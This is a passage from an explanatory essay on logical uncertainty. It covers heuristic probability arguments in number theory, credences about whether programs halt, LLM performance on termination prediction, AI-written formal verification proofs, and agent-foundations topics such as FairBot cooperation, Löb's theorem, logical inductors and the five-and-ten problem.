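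For a given a, consider the numbers from aⁿ to 2aⁿ. There are aⁿ of them. Exactly a of them have the form aⁿ + bⁿ with b no larger than a, and about (2^(1/n) − 1) × a are nth powers. If these two properties are independent, the expected number of solutions for this a is about (2^(1/n) − 1)/aⁿ⁻². Adding this up over all a gives a finite total when n is 4 or more, but when n is 3 the total grows without limit. The estimated chances of a solution are:

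| n | Chance of a solution |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.14% |
| 6 or more | 0.005% in total |

For n = 4, checking that there is no solution with a = 6 lowers the estimated probability of a solution from 2.8% to 2.3%. Counting only solutions with no common factor, since all others are multiples of these, lowers it to 1.4%. Two more corrections, for how fourth powers are spaced and for their remainders on division by 5, raise it to 2.2%. After checking a modest number of further cases, one can be 99.99% confident that there is no solution. In fact, there is none for n = 4 or any larger n, as predicted.

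Heuristic arguments have also done better than a famous mathematician. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive whole numbers. The heuristic argument predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest solution:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

The Riemann hypothesis, now proved, is another success, because treating the primes as a random set predicts it.

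The coin model does less well on the five-state machine that halts at step 47,176,870. Brubaker describes a short program that Pascal Michel found in 1993 and that does the same thing as this machine. It repeatedly changes a number x and halts when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. A random number does so a third of the time, so one would expect the program to halt after about three values. The first 14 values all leave other remainders, which has a chance of about 1 in 290. But researchers noticed this machine because it ran longer than millions of others, so some luck is unsurprising. Antihydra also came out of a large search, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ six-state tables. The size of the search would matter if Antihydra's chance of halting were still 0.008, but it makes no practical difference to a chance of 10^−28,723,042,565.

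These examples don't give an error rate, since most are well-known cases chosen to illustrate the method. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia, but that doesn't measure how often the method is right.

The clearest failure is Fermat's equation with n = 3, a³ + b³ = c³. By the heuristic argument, a solution exists with probability 1, but there is none. Testing small cases would not have revealed the mistake quickly. The expected number of solutions with numbers up to a million is only about three, so there is about a 5% chance of finding none even if the model is right. The prediction was overturned by an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Mathematicians showed that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way,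 so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Solutions for different values of a are therefore far from independent.

A similar discovery about Antihydra would have to connect the parities in one part of the sequence with those much later, in a way that made more than two thirds of the later values odd. Mahler, Leopold Flatto and others have experimented with the same map since the 1960s, and Andrieu and colleagues tested specifically for uneven patterns, but none of them has found such a connection. That is a good reason to keep the doubt small, but experiments could miss a connection, just as a count of solutions would have missed the identity for cubes.

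## What changes when beliefs about software are treated as probabilities?

People who write or buy ordinary software are in much the same position as the researchers who study Antihydra, but they usually have a deadline. They have the program's text and must decide whether to use it, although they can't follow every run it could make. To decide, they need to know how sure they should be given the computation available to them, and how further computation would affect that belief. Both depend on how much computing they can do, although whether the program halts does not.

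In I. J. Good's view, probabilities can change through thought, so an agent that studies a program's text for ten minutes and one that studies it for a year can reasonably assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9999 to the same claim about it. We can still ask whether each agent used its time well and whether another hour of study would have been worthwhile.

Suppose a firm is about to install a payment program in thousands of parking meters. A meter will freeze if it gets an input that makes the program run forever. The firm has the code and wants to know how likely it is that such an input exists.

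### Evidence from tests, code and other programs

The firm can start from its record. If one in ten of its earlier programs of this sort looped forever on some input, 0.10 is a sensible credence that the new one does too, before anyone looks at it.

Each test run that halts settles the matter for one input. What it shows about the other inputs depends on how often a loop would appear if there were one. Suppose that half of the loops in the firm's earlier programs were common, affecting one random input in 100, and half were rare, affecting one in a million. If every test halts, the credences change like this:

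| Tests so far | Common loop | Rare loop | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | about 0.000002 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 1,000,000 | practically 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The first thousand tests almost rule out an infinite loop that many inputs trigger. The next 999,000 reduce the total probability of an infinite loop only from 0.053 to 0.020, because the program would have halted on most of them even if a few inputs made it loop forever.

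If a test is still running, how strongly that suggests the program will never halt depends on how long halting runs usually take. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to a program halting on a certain input, and 99% of halting runs of such programs finish within a second. After one second without a halt, the agent's probability falls to 0.009/0.109, or about 0.08. If halting runs often took hours, one second without a halt would barely change it.

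A programmer can prove that a loop always ends by finding a whole number in the code that gets smaller on every pass and can't go below 0, such as the number of coins still to count. Suppose the meter program contains twelve loops and has no other way to run forever, and the firm proves in this way that eleven of them always end. How far the original credence of 0.10 falls depends on how much of it came from the twelfth loop. If it was spread evenly over the twelve, it falls to about 0.009. But the firm probably failed to prove the twelfth because that loop is more complicated than the others. If that loop accounted for half of the original credence, the total falls only to 0.053.

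### Install now, test longer or pay for a proof

The firm has run 100 tests without finding a loop, so its credence that the program has one is about 0.071. Suppose a loop would eventually freeze a meter on the street and force a recall costing $200,000, while fixing it before installation would cost $2,000. Another 900 tests cost $500 and take one night. An attempt at a proof costs $6,000 and has a 0.8 chance of settling the question, either by proving that the program always halts or by finding the loop. If the attempt fails, the firm learns nothing.

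| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Install now | $14,100 |
| Run 900 more tests, then install | $10,900 |
| Try for a proof, then install | $8,900 |
| Run the tests, and try for a proof if they find nothing | $8,600 |

The first figure is 0.0705 × $200,000. The extra tests would almost certainly catch a common loop but would probably miss a rare one, so the expected loss is still about $10,300, plus the cost of testing. The main drawbacks of attempting the proof are the fee and a 0.2 chance of being no better informed. Testing first is slightly cheaper than attempting the proof alone. The tests cost $500, but they save about $750 on average by catching a common loop when the proof attempt would fail, and about $110 more by avoiding the fee when they find a loop.

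After 1,000 tests without a loop, a proof attempt is worth up to about $8,300 to the firm. This figure applies Good's theorem on the value of further computation to a proof search. Whether to attempt the proof also depends on the deadline. If the attempt takes two weeks and each week of delay costs $5,000, the delay costs more than the attempt is worth, so the firm should run the tests and install. The value of more computation also depends on how the firm divided its original credence. If it had assigned nine tenths of its credence in a loop to rare loops instead of half, the 900 tests would save only about $250 after their own cost. The firm therefore needs some estimate of which kinds of mistake are likely before it can tell whether more testing is worthwhile.

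Until recently, few firms would have considered the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line. At that rate, a thousand-line meter program would need about 500 days of expert work, which would cost far more than $8,300. Kleppmann points out that for most systems, people expected bugs to cost less than the proofs that would rule them out. An online post, *please measure verification burden*, proposes that researchers who use AI to write proofs report what each proof cost relative to writing the program, and how much this ratio varies from task to task. The variation matters because an average could mislead a buyer with one particular program.

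### Why verifiers sometimes have to answer "unknown"

Program verifiers, which engineers use to check software, normally answer yes, no or unknown, and are supposed to be right whenever they answer yes or no. Rice's theorem (1953) shows why they need the third answer. If a property depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and some programs have the property while others don't, then no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

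No program can always determine whether another program prints 0 on every input. If a program R could, we could use it to find out whether any program M halts on an input x. We would write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on x, and then prints 0. This new program prints 0 on every input if M halts on x, and never prints anything if M runs forever. We could therefore use R's answer about the new program to determine whether M halts on x, but Turing's theorem rules out a general method for that.

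The same argument works for other properties. If a program that always loops lacks the property, we replace "prints 0" with the behavior of some program that has it. If the looping program has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2026) lists memory safety and whether two programs are equivalent among the questions that the theorem covers.

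Strictly speaking, the theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has only finitely many configurations, so a program running alone on it must eventually halt or return to an earlier configuration and repeat forever. But a gigabyte of memory allows about 10^2,400,000,000 configurations, so this rarely helps in determining whether a program will halt.

"Unknown" may be accurate, but it leaves out information that a credence would include. A verifier may return it both for a program that has passed a million tests and has one loop left to check and for a program that nobody has ever run. An agent that gives these programs credences of 0.99 and 0.6 can install the first and keep testing the second. It can also convert its credences into the verifier's three answers, for example by answering "yes" above 0.95, "no" below 0.05 and "unknown" otherwise, but nobody can recover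 the credences from those answers.

Sound verifiers still have an advantage over programs that estimate probabilities, because when a verifier accepts a program, the user can rely on a proof. Any program can print "0.99", so the user has reason to trust that number only if the program has a good record with such estimates.

### Language models in a termination contest

Sultan and colleagues tested how well large language models can predict whether a program halts on every possible input. They used 2,328 C programs from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), about 66% of which do. If a model predicted that a program can run forever, it also had to provide a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could repeat endlessly. The software verifier UAutomizer then checked the witness.

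The contest scores each answer as follows:

| Answer | Program always halts | Program can run forever |
|---|---|---|
| "Always halts" | +2 | −32 |
| "Can run forever", with a valid witness | −16 | +1 |
| "Can run forever", without one | −16 | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |

The largest penalty is for answering "always halts" about a program that can run forever, since someone might then put the program into use. An agent with credence p that a program always halts expects 2p − 32(1 − p) points from that answer, which is positive only if p is greater than 16/17, or about 0.94. To answer "can run forever", an agent that is sure its witness is valid needs equally high credence that the program can run forever. If only 41% of its witnesses are valid, it needs about 0.975. An agent that knew only that 66% of the programs always halt should answer "unknown" every time and score 0. If it answered "always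 halts" every time, it would be right about two thirds of the programs but score about −22,600, before the contest's weighting of categories.

To avoid such penalties, Sultan and colleagues generated 20 answers from each model for every program and drew ten of them at random. They accepted the answer if all ten agreed, ignoring any that were "unknown", and otherwise recorded "unknown". OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best:

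| Model | Score with ten answers | Programs left "unknown" | F1 for "can run forever", one answer | Correct "can run forever" answers with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,520 | 3% | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3,448 | 8% | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 3,129 | 22% | 0.80 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,895 | 23% | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 546 | 30% | 0.49 | 27.3% |

In the 2025 contest, GPT-5 and Claude would have come second and third, behind a verifier called PROTON and ahead of UAutomizer. The comparison isn't exact, because the verifiers had 15 minutes on four processor cores for each program, while the models ran on different and generally more expensive hardware and answered ten times.

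F1 combines two fractions: how many of a model's "can run forever" answers were right, and how many of the programs that can run forever it identified. A perfect model would score 1. GPT-5 scored 0.98 for programs that always halt and 0.97 for those that don't. With ten answers, the second score was 0.96, because F1 counts "unknown" as a mistake. Only about 41% of GPT-5's correct "can run forever" answers came with a valid witness, and the rest earned no points. None of its witnesses failed because of their format, so UAutomizer must have rejected the invalid ones for their content.

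The gap narrowed when Sultan and colleagues asked for a simpler kind of proof, a condition that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever, such as "x is negative and y is 0". On 40 short programs, Claude's first answer was correct 87% of the time, compared with 80% for graphs on the same programs. On 40 programs whose conditions involve products or squares, the rate was about 77%.

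The contest gives no credit for a correct "can run forever" answer without a valid witness, but someone deciding whether to install the program would still want to know it. The published rates imply that about 97% of GPT-5's "can run forever" answers were right, including about 95% of those without a valid witness. So on these programs, the lack of a valid witness was only weak evidence that the answer was wrong.

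### Accurate answers and calibrated credences

An agent is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the programs it gives a 0.8 credence of halting do halt. The experiment didn't ask the models for probabilities, so it couldn't test this directly. The scoring depends only on which side of a threshold a credence falls, so a model with a credence of 0.95 in an answer would get the same score as one with 0.9999.

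Ten answers from one model are not independent evidence, because they come from the same training and a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others. Even unanimous agreement therefore doesn't establish that the answer is almost certain. A split vote might also be informative, but the rule discards that information by turning both nine to one and five to five into "unknown". One could check whether programs that got nine votes out of ten for halting halted about 90% of the time. If so, the share of votes could serve as a credence.

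A credence based on accuracy in one collection of programs can also be wrong for another. GPT-5 wrongly answered "can run forever" for about 1.7% of the programs that always halt. In SV-COMP, where about a third of the programs can run forever, about 97% of its "can run forever" answers were still right. But if only 1% of a firm's programs could run forever, and GPT-5 made mistakes at the same rates, only about 37% of those answers would be right, and a firm that relied on the 97% figure would be badly overconfident.

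Error rates measured on SV-COMP's programs may not hold for other programs. GPT-5 made almost no mistakes on programs with simple loops, arrays or recursion, and most of its errors were on programs that run several threads at once. All the models did worse on longer programs, so an agent should give less weight to a model's answer about a long program with many threads. SV-COMP's programs weren't chosen to defeat language models, and an agent can't use error rates on such programs to predict how a model would do on one built to prove it wrong.

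*CWM* (2025), from Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, presents a model trained partly on records of running code, including more than 120 million Python functions. Each record shows the program's variables after every line, so the model learns to predict each step of execution. In another test, its developers gave CWM and Qwen3 easier programs, which were simplified Python functions translated from SV-COMP and another collection of termination problems. Sultan and colleagues describe both models' performance on these functions as strong, but on the full set of C programs CWM's F1 for "can run forever" was only 0.80.

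### Proofs are getting cheaper

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025. Later models' work on software is easiest to see in the proofs they have written. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with tools and staff from the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of automatically generated inputs.

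The project turned these tests into general claims. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as exiting normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Taken literally, this includes halting, because a program in an endless loop never exits. More than 10^150,000,000 inputs are below that size, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them. Rocq is the current name of Coq, the proof checker used for the fifth busy beaver number.

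Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs to verify 123 open source libraries (Smith, 2026). One program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow a buffer.

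The work took a few weeks, whereas the seL4 proof alone took 20 person-years. The seL4 proof established much more, namely that the kernel does what its specification requires, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a reduction in effort this large could easily bring the cost of a proof below the $8,300 it was worth to the parking meter firm. It would then make sense for the firm to buy the proof, even though its credence had not changed.

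Other groups have since gone further in some respects. The security firm Zellic announced a proof covering a whole Linux program on x86, a common type of processor that is harder to model than the RISC-V chips in Anthropic's project (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proved security properties of the encryption library behind the messaging service Signal (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines.

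Anthropic's proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests feed data into the libraries, and don't rule out bugs elsewhere. They assume that the program has a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and that the RISC-V chip and Linux system behave as the model describes. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these. An agent still has to assign a probability that the program meets each of these specifications, and the failed attempt is part of its evidence.

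A completed proof removes logical uncertainty about whether a statement is true of a mathematical model of the software, but it leaves environmental uncertainty about whether the real machine fits that model. The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, which people have to trust. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things, and that formally verified systems can still have bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives an example in which random testing of a verified data-compression program exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's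 runtime, the supporting software that the program needed in order to run.

The parking meter firm can treat this doubt as it treated the others. Suppose it has a proof that the program always halts, but gives a credence of 0.01 to the meters differing from the proof's model in a way that will make them freeze. Its expected loss is still $2,000. More proofs about the same model won't reduce that figure, but running the program on a few real meters might.

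## What follows when the program is another agent, or the agent itself?

The parking meter program runs the same way whatever the firm believes about it, but another agent's program may not, because it can contain instructions for predicting whoever is reading it and acting on the prediction. An agent considering rewriting its own code faces a similar problem, since it has to judge the new version before using it and can't test everything that version will ever do.

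These two cases led researchers in agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoner inside the world should think and choose, to work on logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list it alongside decision theory and "Vingean reflection", the study of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons better than it does. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no test that always finishes can accept exactly the self-rewrites that are improvements. Like the program d described earlier, a rewrite can defeat the test by working well if the test rejects it and badly if the test accepts it.

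### Programs that cooperate when they find a proof

The usual example with two agents is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs in Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a player receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

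Each player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would each get if both cooperated.

Now suppose the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two copies cooperate, and neither designer could do better by entering a different program. But adding a comment to one copy makes them both defect.

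Critch studies FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does, not on how the opponent's code is written. FairBot searches all strings of up to k characters for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

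The limit k on proof length can change the result. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) also describes CUPOD, a counterpart to FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Against a program that always defects, CUPOD defects if k is a billion characters but cooperates if k is 10, because no proof of the defection is that short.

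When two FairBots meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is hard to see, because each needs a proof that the other will cooperate, and it seems that both will search up to the limit and then defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, Critch included, got this wrong at first.

The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955: if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA proves S. We ignore the length limit for now and let S be "both FairBots cooperate".

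1. If PA proves S, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. PA can show this by following the code.
2. With the quoting trick that lets a program contain its own text, we can write a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if PA proves L, then S".
3. Suppose PA proves L. Then PA proves "if PA proves L, then S". It can also check its own proof of L, so it proves "PA proves L". Together these give a proof of S, and by step 1, S is true.
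4. Step 3 has shown that if PA proves L, then S. PA can carry out this argument itself, and its conclusion is equivalent to L. So PA proves L.
5. Since PA proves L, the argument in step 3 gives a PA proof of S.

Neither program has to move first, because the proof doesn't assume that either of them cooperates. With a length limit, the whole proof has to fit into k characters. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem with this limit that holds for all large enough k. The proof of cooperation has to mention k, but writing 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 101 digits, so the proof grows much more slowly than the limit.

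Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked the result in Lean. Levine lists the size of k needed for a particular proof system as an open problem.

FairBot's cooperation is much less fragile than that of Tennenholtz's program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which introduced FairBot without a length limit, points out that two FairBots cooperate even if written in different programming languages. If S is "both CUPODs defect", the same argument shows that two CUPODs with a large enough limit defect against each other, although each would have cooperated if it had found no proof.

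### When the search ends without a proof

When its search fails, FairBot acts as if the opponent will defect, which can be a mistake. Duclaux and colleagues prove that when FairBot meets CUPOD with the same limit, whatever it is, CUPOD cooperates and FairBot defects. They use a version of PA with a symbol for each action, in which the two actions play symmetrical roles.

FairBot searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that FairBot defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, and turns a proof of one claim into an equally long proof of the other. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though FairBot had a valid proof that it cooperates, which is impossible. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action. CUPOD cooperates, but FairBot cannot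 find a proof of this, so it defects.

FairBot may be unable to prove that the other program's search will fail, because the proof has to rule out every string of up to k characters and so may be longer than the limit. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent is CUPOD. Against FairBot its search fails, so it cooperates. FairBot can discover this only by finding a proof of at most k characters that a search through k characters fails. Whether such a proof exists is related to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that no proof of up to n characters reaches a contradiction. So nobody knows whether FairBot cooperates with this program.

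Another approach is to run the opponent's code and copy what it does. Two programs that did this would simulate each other forever, so each must sometimes act without simulating the other. If each has a 1 in 20 chance of cooperating without running a simulation, the chain ends after about twenty simulations on average, and each program in the chain copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. This works only if the opponent's code runs quickly enough.

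Levine notes that FairBot only distinguishes between finding a proof and not finding one, and that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a credence instead. Suppose FairBot's search has failed against 200 programs of a certain kind, and 190 of them cooperated anyway. An agent that knows this can have a credence of 0.95 that the next one will cooperate, while FairBot would treat it like a program that always defects. But if the agent cooperates whenever its credence is that high, it gives up FairBot's guarantee, and about one such opponent in twenty will defect against it.

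To decide what to do, the agent also needs more than a credence that the opponent will cooperate. If this credence is c whatever the agent does, cooperating earns 2c points on average and defecting earns 1 + 2c, so defecting is always better. Cooperation makes sense only if the opponent's choice depends on the agent's. Let p be the agent's credence that the opponent cooperates if the agent does, and q its credence that the opponent cooperates if the agent defects. Then cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 1 + 2q, so the agent should cooperate if p exceeds q by more than 1/2. Against an opponent that predicts well, p might be 0.95 and q 0.10, which gives 1.9 points for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. To find both p and q, however, the agent has to suppose that its own program does something it won't do.

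### Trusting one's later credences

A logical inductor is also a program, so some sentences of arithmetic are about its own future credences. *Logical Induction* proves that the inductor's present credences come to match the credences it expects to have later.

Let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be a quickly computable list of sentences, and for each day n let f(n) be a later day. It must be possible to compute f(n) in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of f(n) itself. The theorem is that

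Pₙ(Aₙ) − Eₙ(the credence in Aₙ on day f(n)) approaches 0 as n grows.

Here Eₙ is the agent's expected value on day n. It is the average of its credences in the n claims that the later credence will be above 0, above 1/n, above 2/n, and so on up to (n − 1)/n.

If the agent prices Aₙ at 40 cents but expects a later price of 60, a trader can profit from the gap. It buys a share in Aₙ for 40 cents. It also sells n small tickets, one for each of those n claims, for a total of 60 cents. Each ticket pays 1/n dollars if its claim is true. On day f(n), the trader sells the share at the new price and pays out almost exactly that amount on the tickets, so it keeps about 20 cents whether the price has gone up or down. If such a gap kept appearing, the trader could profit without limit. The trader needs the conditions on Aₙ and f to write the sentences in time and to recognize day f(n).

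A second theorem is about trust. Roughly, if the agent supposes that it will later give Aₙ a credence above 0.95, it should already give Aₙ at least about 0.95 on that supposition. To state this exactly, let pₙ be a threshold and δₙ a small margin. Let the weight wₙ be 0 if the later credence is pₙ or less, 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, and in proportion in between. Let Tₙ be 1 if Aₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Then

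Eₙ(Tₙ × wₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(wₙ) − εₙ, where the error εₙ approaches 0.

An efficient program must be able to compute the margins, and the thresholds can depend on past and present prices through the kind of formula traders use. If the agent thinks its credence is very unlikely to pass the threshold, both expected values are close to 0 and the theorem implies very little.

These theorems are about one program that gets more time to think, so they don't show whether an agent should trust a rewritten version of itself. Suppose an agent acts only on proofs in PA and wants to approve a successor that does the same, on the grounds that whatever the successor proves will be true. The agent would have to prove "if PA proves S, then S" for every sentence S. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove every S, including 0 = 1. Demski and Garrabrant call this the Löbian obstacle. They add that agents that trust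 their future selves without any such reason may put a task off forever, because they can always do it later. Logical inductors avoid the obstacle because they trust their later credences only approximately.

### Sentences about their own price

For each day n, let Bₙ be the sentence "the price of Bₙ on day n is below 80 cents", which we can write with the same quoting trick. Bₙ resembles the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", but there is no contradiction, because the algorithm sets some price on day n and that price makes Bₙ either true or false. For example, Bₙ is true if the price is 50 cents and false if it is 90 cents. But the agent can't be certain of the right answer, because a price near $1 would make Bₙ false and a price near $0 would make it true.

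*Logical Induction* proves that the price of Bₙ on day n approaches 80 cents. Otherwise, as with lists of theorems, a patient trader could profit without limit:

- If the price were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be false, and the trader could make at least 81 cents each time by selling a share.
- If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would be true, and the trader could make at least 21 cents each time by buying one.

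The same is true of any other margin. Traders can't exploit the tiny differences that remain, because their orders must change continuously with the price. A trader that buys below 80 cents and sells above it therefore trades almost nothing when the price is near 80 cents.

The share of these sentences that are true also keeps returning close to 80% in the long run, so 0.8 is a reasonable credence for them, even though each is easy to settle once its day has passed.

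Such sentences are also why the trust theorem uses a gradual weight. Let Cₙ be "the price of Cₙ on day f(n) will be below 50 cents". If the later price is 50 cents or more, Cₙ is false, so an agent that supposes this should give Cₙ a credence near 0. A sharp cutoff would wrongly require a credence of at least 0.5. With the gradual weight, the agent can trust its later credences in general without deferring to them in cases like this one.

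Logical inductors also learn what their present credences are. For a quickly computable list of sentences, the agent becomes nearly certain whether its credence in each sentence lies between two given bounds, as long as the credence is not too close to either bound. An agent that knows its own credences this well may also know what it is about to do, which causes problems when it has to choose.

### The five-and-ten problem

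Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant describe the situation with two programs. The universe, U, outputs 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. The agent, A, knows both programs and does the following:

- It spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
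- If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

This design can fail even though the $5 bill is never worth more. Let S be the sentence "if A outputs 5 then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0".

1. Suppose that S has a proof short enough for A to find. Then A finds it and outputs 5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. U then outputs 5, so the first half of S is true.
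3. A does not output 10. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S has such a proof, S is true. PA can prove this by following the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. If A searches for long enough, it finds a proof and takes the $5.

The statement PA proved, "if A outputs 10 then U outputs 0", is true because A doesn't output 10. "If A outputs 10 then U outputs a million" is true for the same reason. The agent's mistake is to treat the first statement as a prediction of what it would get by taking the $10. It can't correct this by thinking for longer, because the proof is valid.

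One possible repair is to search for short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a payoff for each action. This works here because the proof that each bill pays its own value is very short. But if we replace U with a more complicated program that has the same outputs, the proof of the real payoffs gets longer, while the misleading proof stays about the same length. The agent may then find the misleading proof first.

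### Why credences don't settle the choice

Logical uncertainty helps with part of this problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, its expected payoff conditional on taking it is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An agent that hasn't yet worked out its own action can assign credences of, say, 0.6 to taking the $10 and 0.4 to taking the $5, then calculate an expected payoff for each.

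But these expected payoffs may not be sensible. With some logical inductors, an agent that compares its actions in this way takes the $5 nearly every day. This can happen when one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the $10 will pay nothing, on the condition that the bets lapse if the agent takes the $5. The bets lower the expected payoff from the $10 to about 0, so the agent takes the $5, the bets lapse, and the trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. The logical induction criterion rules out only pricing errors that a trader can make money from, and no trader can make money from this one while the bets keep lapsing.

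Having the agent doubt its own hardware doesn't solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, but only because it would be malfunctioning.

The agent could instead explore by taking each action at random on, say, 1% of days. It then finds out what the $10 is worth, the trader loses its bets, and the agent learns to take the $10 on about 99% of days. Exploring can be disastrous if some actions are dangerous, and a random action may have different effects from the same action taken habitually. Another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples has an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its code. Stealing at random might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't predict it, but the interviewer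 would foresee a habit of stealing and not hire the agent.

Suppose that, whichever bill it takes, the agent also receives a bonus of $100 times its credence, just before choosing, that it will take the $5. An agent that took the $5 on 99% of days would average about $104 a day. But the credence is already fixed when the agent chooses, so whenever it explores, it finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more. It therefore learns to take the $10 on 99% of days and averages about $11.

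People disagree about whether this agent is making a mistake. On one view, an agent should consider only what its action causes, and the action can't change a credence that came before it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues that the agent should instead suppose that its decision algorithm has a different output everywhere it runs. If two copies of a program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, they will make the same choice (in the earlier notation, p is 1 and q is 0), so each should cooperate, because each gets 2 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect.

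That 2015 work adds that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to make such suppositions precise. If a program outputs 5, then "it outputs 10" contradicts the rules of arithmetic, and we have to decide which other facts to keep. *Logical Induction* compares this with asking what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. In 1993, a mathematician could answer sensibly by describing the consequences for elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, mathematicians could derive anything from its falsehood, including 1 = 2. A logical inductor may well have reasonable credences about such a supposition long before it is disproved, but no theorem guarantees this.

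In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that an agent learn the consequences of its actions by computing what earlier versions of itself did. This gives the agent real evidence about the actions those versions took, but not about actions that none of them took.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted differently should equal its ordinary conditional expectations, because otherwise it is open to a Dutch book. It also accepts that the Troll Bridge problem is a serious difficulty for agents that choose this way. In this problem, a troll blows up a bridge if an agent with inconsistent reasoning crosses it. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crossed anyway, its reasoning would have to be inconsistent, and the troll would blow up the bridge. The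 agent can therefore prove that if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it can then prove the claim itself. As a result, the agent never crosses, even though its reasoning is consistent and the bridge is safe.
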